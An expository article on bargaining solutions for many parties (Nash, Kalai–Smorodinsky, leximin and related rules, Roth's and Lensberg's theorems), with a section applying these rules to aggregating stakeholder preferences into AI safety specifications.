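# How bargaining solutions behave as the number of parties grows

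## The bargaining problem with many parties and the rules that solve it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that deals with parties who would all gain from some agreement but prefer different ones, such as employers and unions negotiating wages or states drafting a treaty. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every such situation, given what the parties could achieve together and what each gets if they fail to agree. John Nash published the first in 1950. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky laid the foundations for the best-known alternative in 1975, and Kalai added the egalitarian rule in 1977.

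Economists worked out much of this theory for two parties, partly because most real negotiations have two sides and partly because two utilities can be plotted on a flat diagram. Combining the interests of a city's residents, or of every institution with a stake in a technology, is a different problem. Some properties of the familiar rules hold for any number of parties, while others fail once there are three or change gradually as more parties join.

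### The model

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) states the standard model for a fixed number n of parties. The model consists of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. A party can be a person, a group that acts as one, or an institution. Each party assigns a number, its utility, to every possible outcome, so an agreement can be written as a list of n utilities, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The feasible set contains every list that the parties can reach by agreement. The disagreement point d = (d₁, …, dₙ) is the list they get if they do not agree.

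Party i's gain is xᵢ − dᵢ, its utility minus its disagreement utility. The ideal point a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the highest utility each party could get while every other party gets at least its disagreement utility. The parties can rarely all reach their ideal utilities at once.

The parties can reach a point of S other than d only if they all agree, and the outcome is d if any one of them refuses. Each party therefore has a veto, and no subgroup can make a deal of its own. Game theorists call this pure bargaining.

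The model also assumes that S is closed and bounded, so that a best point exists, and convex, which means that the parties can agree on lotteries. For example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each values the toss at the average of the two outings. Free disposal is also assumed, so any party's utility can go down without affecting the others. Finally, the model assumes that at least one feasible point is better than d for every party.

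The rules use only S and d, so two disputes with the same S and the same d get the same answer, even if one is about fishing quotas and the other about child custody. Critics have objected to this feature, but all five rules below share it. Kıbrıs also notes that a rule can be read either as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, which was Nash's own reading, or as advice to an arbitrator about a good compromise.

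### Five rules

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

over all feasible points that leave nobody below the disagreement point. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains gives the same outcome. In the weighted Nash solution each gain carries an exponent pᵢ, with the exponents adding up to one, and a larger exponent stands for more bargaining power.

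The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as S allows. In symbols, (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for every i. Geometrically, the solution is the point where the straight line from d to the ideal point leaves the feasible set.

The egalitarian solution gives every party i the same gain, xᵢ − dᵢ, and makes that gain as large as possible. This is meaningful only if one party's unit of utility is equivalent to another's.

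Leximin makes the smallest gain as large as possible. If several outcomes tie, it maximizes the second-smallest gain, then the third, and so on. Maximin stops after the first step. Relative leximin applies the same procedure as leximin to the fractions (xᵢ − dᵢ)/(aᵢ − dᵢ) instead of the gains.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Since d does not appear in the formula, the rule can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement, unless one restricts the choice to outcomes that give every party at least its payoff at d. Several outcomes can also tie for the largest sum.

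### A tariff negotiation

Kıbrıs illustrates the rules with the European Union and a country that wants to join it. They negotiate over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on goods from the Union during accession. If talks fail, both get utility 0. In one version, the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t. The square root makes the candidate risk-averse, so it prefers a middling tariff for certain to a gamble between a high one and a low one. It also makes the feasible set asymmetric, so the rules do not all choose the same tariff.

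The Nash solution maximises (1 − t)√t, which peaks at t = 1/3, where the Union gets 0.67 and the candidate 0.58. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its payoff at the ideal point, which is the most it could get. That maximum is 1 for both sides, so 1 − t = √t, which gives t ≈ 0.38 and 0.62 for each. The egalitarian rule gives the same answer here, because equal fractions of equal maxima are equal gains. So does leximin, since any change that helps one side hurts the other. The utilitarian sum 1 − t + √t peaks at t = 1/4, where the Union gets 0.75 and the candidate 0.50.

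Writing the Union's utility as 2(1 − t) changes the unit of measurement but not the Union's preferences over tariffs or over lotteries on tariffs.

| Rule | Tariff with Union utility 1 − t | Union, candidate | Tariff with Union utility 2(1 − t) | Union, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.33, 0.58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.24, 0.62 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.78, 0.78 |
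| Leximin | 0.38 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.88, 0.25 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs do not change. The egalitarian and leximin tariffs rise because the Union now appears to gain twice as much from every concession, and the utilitarian tariff drops for the same reason. Anyone who uses one of these three rules therefore has to justify the units used to measure gains.

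Leximin and the egalitarian rule give different outcomes when one party has reached its maximum utility and the other can still gain. With the original utilities, if a law caps the tariff at 1/4, the candidate can get at most 0.5. The egalitarian rule then gives each party 0.5, while leximin selects a tariff of 1/4, which gives the candidate the same 0.5 and the Union 0.75. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for one party and worse for none, and weakly Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome is better for every party. The egalitarian outcome under the cap is only weakly Pareto optimal.

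### The axioms behind the rules

Theorists usually justify a rule by listing properties, or axioms, and proving that only this rule has them all. Nash listed four:

- Pareto optimality: the outcome is Pareto optimal.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions in the problem are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change the underlying agreement.
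- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, it remains the choice. Nash's own name for this was independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof for two parties uses scale invariance to rescale the problem so that d is (0, 0) and the Nash outcome is (1, 1). Because (1, 1) has the largest product and S is convex, all of S lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. S therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region that also lies on or below that line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the choice of (1, 1) in the larger region, and contraction independence then requires the same choice in S. The same steps work for n parties, with x₁ + … + xₙ = n in place of the line. Without symmetry, the weighted Nash solutions also satisfy the remaining axioms.

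Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence, and a cap of 1/2 on the tariff shows how their rule violates it. Under the original utilities, no rule in the table selected a tariff above 1/2, so the cap removes none of their choices, and the Nash tariff stays at 1/3. But the cap lowers the candidate's highest possible utility from 1 to 0.71, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff falls with it, from 0.38 to 0.27. The two rules differ on whether losing options that neither had selected should affect the outcome.

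Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's ideal utility stays the same. The Nash solution violates this. If d = (0, 0) and the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), the Nash outcome is (0.75, 0.75). If the set grows to have corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1), both ideal utilities are still 1, but the Nash outcome moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party gets less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome rises from 0.75 to 0.77 for each party.

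With two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only rule satisfying individual monotonicity and Nash's other three axioms. With three or more parties, the rule can fail Pareto optimality, so the theorem does not extend to larger numbers as smoothly as Nash's does.

The egalitarian rule also has a characterisation, which Kıbrıs traces to Kalai's 1977 paper. The rule is only partly scale invariant, since changing the unit of a party's utility can change the outcome but shifting its zero cannot, and it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. However, it satisfies strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal point changes.

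### What "more parties" can mean

All of this holds n fixed. Letting n grow is ambiguous, because a new party can change the feasible set in quite different ways.

A new party may bring only a claim on a fixed resource. If ten people divide a sum of money that they all value in the same linear way, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules each give everyone a tenth, and with twenty people everyone gets a twentieth.

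Newcomers may instead be copies of the existing parties who bring their own resources. For example, two farms that share a harvester become four farms with two harvesters. The resources grow along with the number of parties, so nobody has to lose. Theorists call this replication, though they also use the word for copies who bring nothing.

Often the parties are bargaining over one shared decision, such as a speed limit or a building code, rather than dividing something. An additional resident doesn't use up any of it but does add another interest, and whether the existing residents lose depends on what the new resident wants.

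A new party may matter mainly because it adds one more veto. Pure bargaining assumes that some agreement is better for every party than the disagreement point d. That is a mild assumption for two parties who have chosen to negotiate, but a strong one for a thousand. If each party independently finds a given proposal acceptable with probability 0.99, a hundred parties all accept it about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand almost never do. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies a similar problem, with a menu of possible deployments of an AI system and a group of stakeholders who have different minimum standards and answer only "accept" or "reject". The task is to find a deployment, possibly a randomised one, that everyone accepts, or to establish that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Adding a stakeholder can shrink the set of deployments that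 everyone accepts but never enlarge it.

The distinction matters in the tariff example when a second importer joins with the same utility function as the Union, 1 − t. If it brings its own candidate country and the two pairs set separate tariffs, the Nash tariff remains 1/3 in both pairs. If all three parties must share one tariff, the Nash rule maximises (1 − t)²√t, and the tariff falls to 1/5. The utilitarian tariff falls from 1/4 to 1/16. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian tariffs stay at 0.38, because a second party with identical interests does not change the point at which everyone's fraction, or everyone's gain, is equal. A claim that a rule "favours large groups" or "protects incumbents" therefore means little without knowing what the additional parties bring with them.

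### Whose interests a safety specification expresses

The same question has come up in AI safety through a proposal for systems with provable guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states formally which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

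The verifier can establish that a system stays within a limit, but somebody has to choose the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also expect formal specifications to make political agreement easier, because outsiders can inspect and challenge them, and parties who do not trust each other can check the same proof, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties. They leave open how to get from many people's views to one specification.

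Their own examples show that the number of parties can grow in several ways. In one, a data centre allocates computing capacity among its tenants, which is close to dividing a fixed resource among more claimants. In another, a system screens orders for synthetic DNA and rejects sequences whose risk of harmful use exceeds a set bound. The same bound applies to laboratories that want quick approval and to members of the public who will never order DNA but could suffer from a pathogen. If several regulators each had to approve the bound, each would also hold a veto. The disagreement point must be settled too. It might be that nobody deploys the system, or that somebody deploys it without an agreed specification, and these give the parties very different fallback positions.

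Who counts as a party is also an open question. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, include everyone affected by a system, which can mean the general public, but allow advocacy organisations or regulators to represent people who lack the expertise. They add that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and that a democratic process should set those weights. Their tools come from social choice theory, a neighbouring field that studies how to combine preferences over alternatives, as in voting, and usually works without a disagreement point.

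The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has sought research on bargaining rules through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme's October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" as an open problem, for cases where stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. One example is merging several parties' specifications, each with states to reach and states to avoid, into a single function that scores a system's whole course of action. ARIA offered £3.4 million for work on this and other social questions about the programme, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists six funded teams.

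ARIA has since moved the programme's focus from specialised AI systems to the general verification tools they use, because AI capabilities had advanced so fast, as it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is now programme director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still asks for ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risk and for quantitative bargaining solutions to aggregate their preferences. Ammann names no particular rule, but she adds that the methods should also work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain, a condition the textbook model leaves out.

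## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with three or more parties

With two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is always Pareto optimal. Set d at (0, 0) and both ideal utilities at 1, so that the solution is the highest feasible point of the form (t, t), and suppose t is below 1. If another feasible point gave the first party t and the second party more, it would lie above the diagonal. The point where the first party gets its ideal utility of 1 lies on or below the diagonal. By convexity, the segment between these two points is feasible, and it crosses the diagonal beyond (t, t), which contradicts (t, t) being the highest feasible point on the diagonal.

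With three parties, this argument fails because a segment can pass the line from d to the ideal point without touching it. Roth (1979) proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that replacing the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with another rule does not solve the problem.

### Roth's theorem

By the theorem, no rule for three or more parties satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. Restricted monotonicity requires that no party end up with less when the feasible set grows while d and the ideal point stay the same. It is weaker than individual monotonicity, but Roth notes that Kalai and Smorodinsky needed no stronger monotonicity axiom for their two-party result.

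The proof compares two feasible sets, both with disagreement point d = (0, …, 0). The first, S, can represent a town where two residents claim the same plot of land and all the others want a new water supply. Only two agreements are on offer, and both provide the water. One gives the plot to the second claimant, with utilities p = (0, 1, 1, …, 1), and the other gives it to the first, with utilities q = (1, 0, 1, …, 1). S contains p, q, d and all lotteries among them.

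The Pareto optimal points of S are those on the segment between p and q. Any Pareto optimal rule therefore gives party 3, who only wants water, a utility of 1.

The second set, T, contains every list of utilities between 0 and 1 that add up to at most n − 1. The parties' positions in T are interchangeable, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each of them (n − 1)/n. Because T contains S and both sets have the ideal point (1, 1, …, 1), restricted monotonicity requires that party 3 get at least as much in T as in S. But party 3 gets 1 in S and only (n − 1)/n in T, a contradiction. It doesn't arise with two parties, because there is no party 3 and S and T are the same triangle.

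The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies symmetry and restricted monotonicity for any number of parties, so with three or more parties it must violate Pareto optimality. In S, it selects the disagreement point, the worst possible outcome. A lottery with probability α of p and β of q gives the parties utilities (β, α, α + β, …, α + β). Since all ideal utilities are 1, the solution must give every party the same utility, which happens only if α and β are both zero. The town therefore gets no water supply, although a coin toss between the two agreements would give each claimant 1/2 and everyone else 1.

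The contradiction in the proof is between 1 and (n − 1)/n. The problem does not fade as parties are added, even though the difference, 1/n, shrinks from a third with three parties to a millionth with a million. The difference only shows that the axioms are incompatible, not how much any rule loses. In S, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution loses everything for every n ≥ 3.

### A dispute between two parties among a million

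Many authors would object to S because it lacks free disposal. The town cannot build only half the water supply without also halving its chance of settling the dispute over the plot. With free disposal, the feasible set contains every list of utilities between 0 and 1 in which the two claimants' utilities add up to at most 1.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives every party 1/2, because the claimants cannot both have more than that and the rule gives everyone the same fraction. The Nash solution and relative leximin both choose (1/2, 1/2, 1, …, 1). If the town has a million residents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves 999,998 of them with half of what they could have because of a dispute in which they have no stake, and the claimants gain nothing from it.

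This outcome is weakly Pareto optimal, and free disposal guarantees no more than that. If some feasible point were better for every party, free disposal would let the parties lower their utilities from it to reach a point on the line from d to the ideal point that is beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. That is impossible, since the outcome is the last feasible point on the line. But if a feasible point is better for some parties and equally good for the rest, lowering utilities from it cannot reach a point farther along the line, because the rest are already at their Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities. The argument therefore does not rule out such a point, even if it is better for nearly everyone.

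The three axioms also remain incompatible under free disposal. T still contains the enlarged version of S, the ideal points still match, and a Pareto optimal rule still gives party 3 a utility of 1 in the smaller set, so Roth's proof works without changes.

### Feasible sets without the problem

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is Pareto optimal on any feasible set with free disposal where every weakly Pareto optimal point is also Pareto optimal. This condition means that whenever one party could gain without making another worse off, some feasible outcome is better for every party. The condition only has to hold at the outcome the solution selects.

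Dividing a sum of money meets the condition if everyone always wants more, because any spare money can be split among all the parties. Side payments can have the same effect. If the townspeople could transfer utility to the claimants one for one, there would be 999,999 units to share, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give everyone 0.999999.

The condition fails when a party has all it can use, or when its benefits cannot be passed on to those who are held back. It can fail even when each party would like to take everything. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example with three parties, each of whose best outcome leaves the other two with nothing. The parties can choose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), or a lottery among these and the disagreement point (0, 0, 0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky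 solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), even though (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) is available.

The condition is natural if a million people are dividing one budget, but much less plausible if they are agreeing on a long package of rules. Most people will have no stake in most of the rules, and so nothing to trade on them.

### Imai's lexicographic extension

The usual repair is relative leximin, which Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, characterised for n parties. With free disposal, the procedure is as follows:

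1. Rescale utilities so that every party has a disagreement utility of 0 and an ideal utility of 1.
2. Raise all utilities from 0 at the same rate until at least one party can go no further. This point is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.
3. Fix the utilities of the parties that are stuck, and keep raising the others at the same rate until another party gets stuck.
4. Repeat until nobody can gain, then convert back to the original units.

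At least one party drops out in each round, so a problem with n parties takes at most n rounds. The procedure stops only when no party can gain without another losing, so the outcome is Pareto optimal. In the three-party example, the first round raises everyone to 0.6 and the second raises the third party to 0.7. In the town, the claimants stop at 1/2 and everyone else continues to 1. With two parties, the rule coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

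Relative leximin is Pareto optimal and symmetric, so Roth's theorem implies that it must violate restricted monotonicity. Imai keeps a weaker version of monotonicity, under which a party must not lose when the feasible set grows but the combinations of utilities available to the other parties stay the same (as stated in Driesen (2016), *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*). Imai's other axioms are Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and a limited form of contraction independence, which applies only if the ideal point stays the same. Relative leximin is the only rule that satisfies all five.

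The town shows how much protection the weaker axiom gives. Suppose new options enlarge the feasible set to T. The axiom protects each claimant, because everybody else could already reach a utility of 1 together if that claimant took nothing. Each claimant's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.999999. The axiom does not protect the residents who only want water, because the new options let both claimants do well at the same time. Each of these 999,998 residents drops from 1 to 0.999999, and together they lose exactly as much as the two claimants gain.

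Relative leximin also loses continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the feasible set can greatly change the outcome. Suppose the water pipe has to cross the disputed plot and slightly reduces its value. If the other residents all have utility 0.5, the claimants' utilities can add up to 1. If the others all have utility 1, the claimants' utilities can add up to only 0.99. Between these levels, the maximum sum falls linearly as the others' total utility rises. Everyone's ideal utility is still 1. The table gives the outcomes for a million parties.

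| Feasible set | Kalai–Smorodinsky: each claimant, each other resident | Relative leximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water costs the claimants nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Water costs the claimants a little | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.495, 1 |
| Larger set T | 0.999999 for all | 0.999999 for all | 0.999999 for all |

In the second row, relative leximin withholds half the water from 999,998 people to spare two claimants a loss of 0.005 each. It would do the same if the loss were a thousand times smaller, and would switch to the full supply only if the loss were zero. Imai's extension therefore removes waste when doing so harms nobody, but if doing so harms the worst-off parties even slightly, it may select the same outcome as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

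### Parties with different weights

The procedure treats all parties alike, which may be inappropriate if some represent more people or contribute more to the agreement. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) gives each party a positive weight and raises rescaled utilities at rates proportional to the weights, again fixing each party's utility once it can't rise further. If the first claimant has twice the weight of the second, they get 2/3 and 1/3, while the other residents still reach 1 whatever their weights.

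Driesen shows that the weighted rules need different axioms, because symmetry can no longer determine what happens after the first round. Extending the axioms for the two-party weighted rule determines the point at which the first party can gain no more, but not how the others share the remaining gains. In a large group, this can leave almost the whole division undetermined, as in the town, where the first round settles only the two claimants' utilities. In the 2016 paper, Driesen resolves this with a condition on pairs of parties. If two parties reconsider their shares while everyone else's stay fixed, they must arrive at the same division, provided their ideal utilities have changed in the same proportion.

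### Accepting weak Pareto optimality

One can instead keep the original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and stop requiring full efficiency. Roth showed earlier that Nash's solution can be characterised without Pareto optimality, by requiring that every party get more than its disagreement utility. Rachmilevitch derived an analogous result for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014). Such a result has to exclude sets like Roth's original S, where the solution gives nobody any gain. With free disposal, the town's outcome meets the requirement because everyone gets 1/2. The characterisation gives a reason to use the solution with many parties, but does not reduce the waste.

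Weakening Pareto optimality also admits other rules, such as the egalitarian solution, which is symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and restrictedly monotonic. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) adds two axioms to these three. Midpoint domination guarantees each party at least 1/n of its ideal utility when d is zero. Superadditivity requires that parties do at least as well settling two problems together as settling them separately. The five axioms single out a rule that first gives each party its guaranteed 1/n and then gives every party the same additional gain. This rule differs from both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

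In the town, this rule gives each resident a millionth and then raises everyone to 1/2, so it wastes as much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If parties share a decision and can each get a large part of their ideal utility, the guaranteed 1/n becomes negligible as the number of parties grows, and the rule approaches the egalitarian solution. It then depends on the units in which the parties' utilities are measured.

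### The arbitrator's problem

Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, considers an arbitrator who thinks it fair for the parties to gain equally, as in the egalitarian solution, but also fair for them to sacrifice equally, so that each ends up the same distance below its ideal utility. As a compromise, Rachmilevitch requires a rule to give each party at least the smaller of the two amounts that these principles would assign to it, a condition he calls minimal equity. The arbitrator also wants scale invariance, which neither principle satisfies.

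With two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that meets both requirements. Rachmilevitch claims that no rule meets both with three or more parties, and concludes that the arbitrator then has no compelling solution. His proof sketch relies on there being a problem with several parties in which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates minimal equity, but he doesn't give one.

There can be no such example if the equal-loss outcome exists. Let d be zero and let a be the ideal point. Suppose equal gains give every party e, and equal losses leave every party l below its ideal utility. A lottery that picks the equal-gain outcome with probability l/(e + l) and the equal-loss outcome otherwise gives party i

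[l × e + e × (aᵢ − l)]/(e + l) = e × aᵢ/(e + l).

Every party thus gets the same fraction of its ideal utility, so the lottery lies on the Kalai–Smorodinsky line. The lottery is also feasible, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party at least as much. Party i's utility from the lottery is an average of its utilities under the two principles, so it is at least the smaller of the two. This argument holds for any number of parties.

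With three parties, equal losses may be impossible, which cannot happen with two. Suppose the ideal utilities are 1, 1 and 0.1, and the feasible set is x₁ + x₂ + 10x₃ ≤ 1 with no negative utilities. If all three lost the same amount, each would lose at least 1/6, which would push the third party below its disagreement utility. The arbitrator therefore has no equal-loss outcome to use as a standard.

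When the equal-loss outcome exists, relative leximin also satisfies minimal equity, because under free disposal it never gives a party less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. The arbitrator therefore has at least two scale-invariant rules to choose from, and must choose between restricted monotonicity and Pareto optimality on grounds other than minimal equity.

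## When a party leaves with its share: consistency and the Nash solution

We can also choose between rules by checking whether an agreement still stands after some parties have taken their shares and left. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, gives the example of a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who can build a house for a fixed sum. An arbitrator proposes a division of the money and all three accept it. The bricklayer does his part, collects his pay and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start work unless the painter gives up some of his share. If the two go back to the arbitrator, the painter will expect the original division to stand. A rule is consistent if it always confirms the original division in such cases.

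Suppose a rule selects the outcome x in some problem with disagreement point zero, and some parties leave with their utilities in x. The others face a smaller problem, also with disagreement point zero. Its feasible set is a slice through the original set, containing every list of utilities the remaining parties can reach while those who left keep exactly what they took. Consistency requires that the rule, applied to the slice, give each remaining party what it had in x. This must hold for every subgroup that might remain, provided the slice still allows all members of the subgroup some gain.

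### A three-party example

T denotes the problem in which three parties can choose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (2/3, 1/3, 1). Lotteries and free disposal are allowed, and each party gets 0 if they fail to agree. Parties 1 and 2 together get at most 1. Party 3 gains only from the third agreement, which favours party 1 over party 2.

The Nash solution selects (2/3, 1/3, 1), where the product of the gains is 2/9. If party 3 leaves with 1, the others must keep to the third agreement, because no other agreement gives party 3 that much. They can then get at most 2/3 and 1/3, which is what the Nash solution gives them.

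The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), since all three ideal utilities are 1 and the first two parties cannot both exceed 1/2. If party 3 leaves with 1/2, the others must give the third agreement a probability of at least 1/2. Party 1 can then get at most 5/6 and party 2 at most 2/3, and their total is still at most 1. Applying the solution again gives each the same fraction of its new maximum, so party 1 gets 5/9 and party 2 gets 4/9. Since 5/9 is more than 1/2, party 1 has a reason to reopen the agreement as soon as party 3 leaves.

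| Rule | Outcome in T | Parties 1 and 2 after party 3 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 5/9, 4/9 |
| Relative leximin | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Leximin | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky result comes from the ideal point. Party 2's ideal utility of 1 assumes that party 3 gets nothing. Once party 3's share is fixed, both remaining parties' ideal utilities fall, and party 2's falls further. Waste does not explain the result, since relative leximin wastes nothing in T and still fails consistency.

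The egalitarian solution is consistent in T but not elsewhere. Suppose three parties can independently reach utilities of up to 1, 2 and 3. The egalitarian solution gives each party 1, but if the first party leaves, the other two get 2 each. Leximin gives the three parties 1, 2 and 3, and the remaining two still get 2 and 3 after the first leaves.

### Harsanyi's pairwise version

John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959, for pairs only. He reasoned that a party will reject a proposed agreement if it expects to win a concession from one other party while everyone else's share stays the same. An agreement can therefore last only if every pair already has what the two-party rule would give it. Harsanyi showed that a continuous rule that meets this condition and gives the Nash solution to every two-party problem must be the Nash solution for any number of parties.

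The argument is easiest to follow when the frontier of the feasible set is smooth. Serrano and Shimomura, in *Beyond Nash Bargaining Theory*, describe the Nash outcome as the point where, for every pair, giving up 1 per cent of one party's gain yields 1 per cent more for the other. These pairwise conditions fix the slope of the frontier in every direction, and only one point in a convex set meets them all. Smooth sets can approximate sets with corners, so the result extends to those sets by continuity.

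T has corners, and there the pairwise conditions do not settle the matter. Take (1/2, 1/2, 3/4), the leximin outcome:

- With party 3 held at 3/4, the Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 half each.
- With party 2 held at 1/2, parties 1 and 3 are both at their maximum.
- With party 1 held at 1/2, party 3 can gain only at party 2's expense, and any such move lowers the product of their two gains.

No pair has a reason to object, yet the product for all three is 3/16, less than the 2/9 at the Nash outcome. The same is true of pairs at every point on the segment between these two outcomes: none has a reason to object. Thomson (2020) notes in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* that the Nash solution therefore fails the converse of consistency, meaning that an outcome can satisfy the rule for every pair without being the rule's outcome for the whole group.

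### Lensberg's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that pairs use the Nash solution. Lensberg (1988), in *Stability and the Nash solution*, removed that assumption. His theorem concerns rules that cover every finite group drawn from an unlimited supply of potential parties, on convex feasible sets with free disposal. The Nash solution is the only such rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto optimality.
- Anonymity: the outcome depends on the shape of the feasible set and not on who the parties are, so another group of the same size facing the same set gets the same utilities.
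- Scale invariance.
- Consistency, which Lensberg calls multilateral stability.

Compared with Nash's own list, anonymity is a somewhat stronger form of symmetry, and consistency takes the place of contraction independence.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains. It is consistent because, when some parties leave with their shares, their gains become a positive constant factor in that product, so the original agreement still maximises the product of the remaining parties' gains.

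The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule will do. Lensberg begins with a two-party problem S, and his construction runs as follows:

1. As in Nash's proof, rescale utilities so that the Nash outcome of S is (1, 1) and all of S lies on or below the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. Suppose for now that the frontier of S follows this line for some distance on both sides of (1, 1).
2. Add more parties and arrange all n of them in a circle. Each party and its right-hand neighbour can choose any point of S while everybody else gets 1. Lotteries and free disposal complete the large problem.
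3. Rotating the circle leaves the large problem unchanged, so anonymity gives everyone the same utility. The utilities can add up to at most n, and everyone can get 1, so Pareto optimality gives everyone 1.
4. Let all but the first two parties leave with 1 each. If the slice that remains is exactly S, consistency requires the rule to choose (1, 1) in S, which is the Nash outcome.

Step 3 requires anonymity because Nash's symmetry axiom applies only to problems that are unchanged by every permutation of the parties, and this problem is unchanged only by rotations.

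Step 4 needs a large circle because lotteries between different pairs' options can add points to the slice. In the worst case, S has corners (1, 1) and (2, 0), so party 2 can get at most 1 in S. With three parties in the circle, party 2 can get 1.5 in the slice. With n parties, the excess is 1/(n − 1), which shrinks as the circle grows. If the frontier is straight from (0.9, 1.1) to (1.1, 0.9), a circle of 11 parties is enough to make the slice exactly S. A shorter straight stretch requires more parties, and if there is no straight stretch, no finite circle works. For those cases, Lensberg adds another party to the original problem so that other pairs face straight stretches. He uses the same method for groups of more than two.

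He also shows that Pareto optimality can be replaced by a much weaker requirement, that a party on its own gets the best option available to it. If an agreement left some party able to gain without anyone else losing, and everyone else then left with their shares, the remaining party would get its maximum. This is more than the agreement gave it, which violates consistency.

### How consistency replaces contraction independence

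Nash's and Lensberg's proofs both place S inside a larger symmetric problem, use symmetry to solve that problem, and then use one further axiom to derive the solution to S. Nash keeps the same parties and deletes options to return to S, while Lensberg adds parties and then removes them.

Lensberg prefers consistency to contraction independence because consistency rests on what an individual party has reason to reject. Contraction independence, in his view, treats the group as a single decision-maker whose best option stays best when other options are removed. The motivations do differ, but replacing contraction independence with consistency does little to help its critics, because Lensberg also finds that Pareto optimality, continuity and consistency together imply contraction independence. Anyone who agrees with Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule that capping the tariff at 1/2 should weaken the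 candidate country must therefore give up one of these three conditions.

In *Stability and Collective Rationality*, Lensberg (1987) proves that any Pareto optimal, continuous rule satisfying the pairwise condition maximises a sum with one term per party, each depending only on that party's utility. A group that uses such a rule therefore ranks outcomes by a fixed social welfare function, although this is not one of the axioms. Adding scale invariance restricts the terms to weighted logarithms, and adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

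### A limited number of parties

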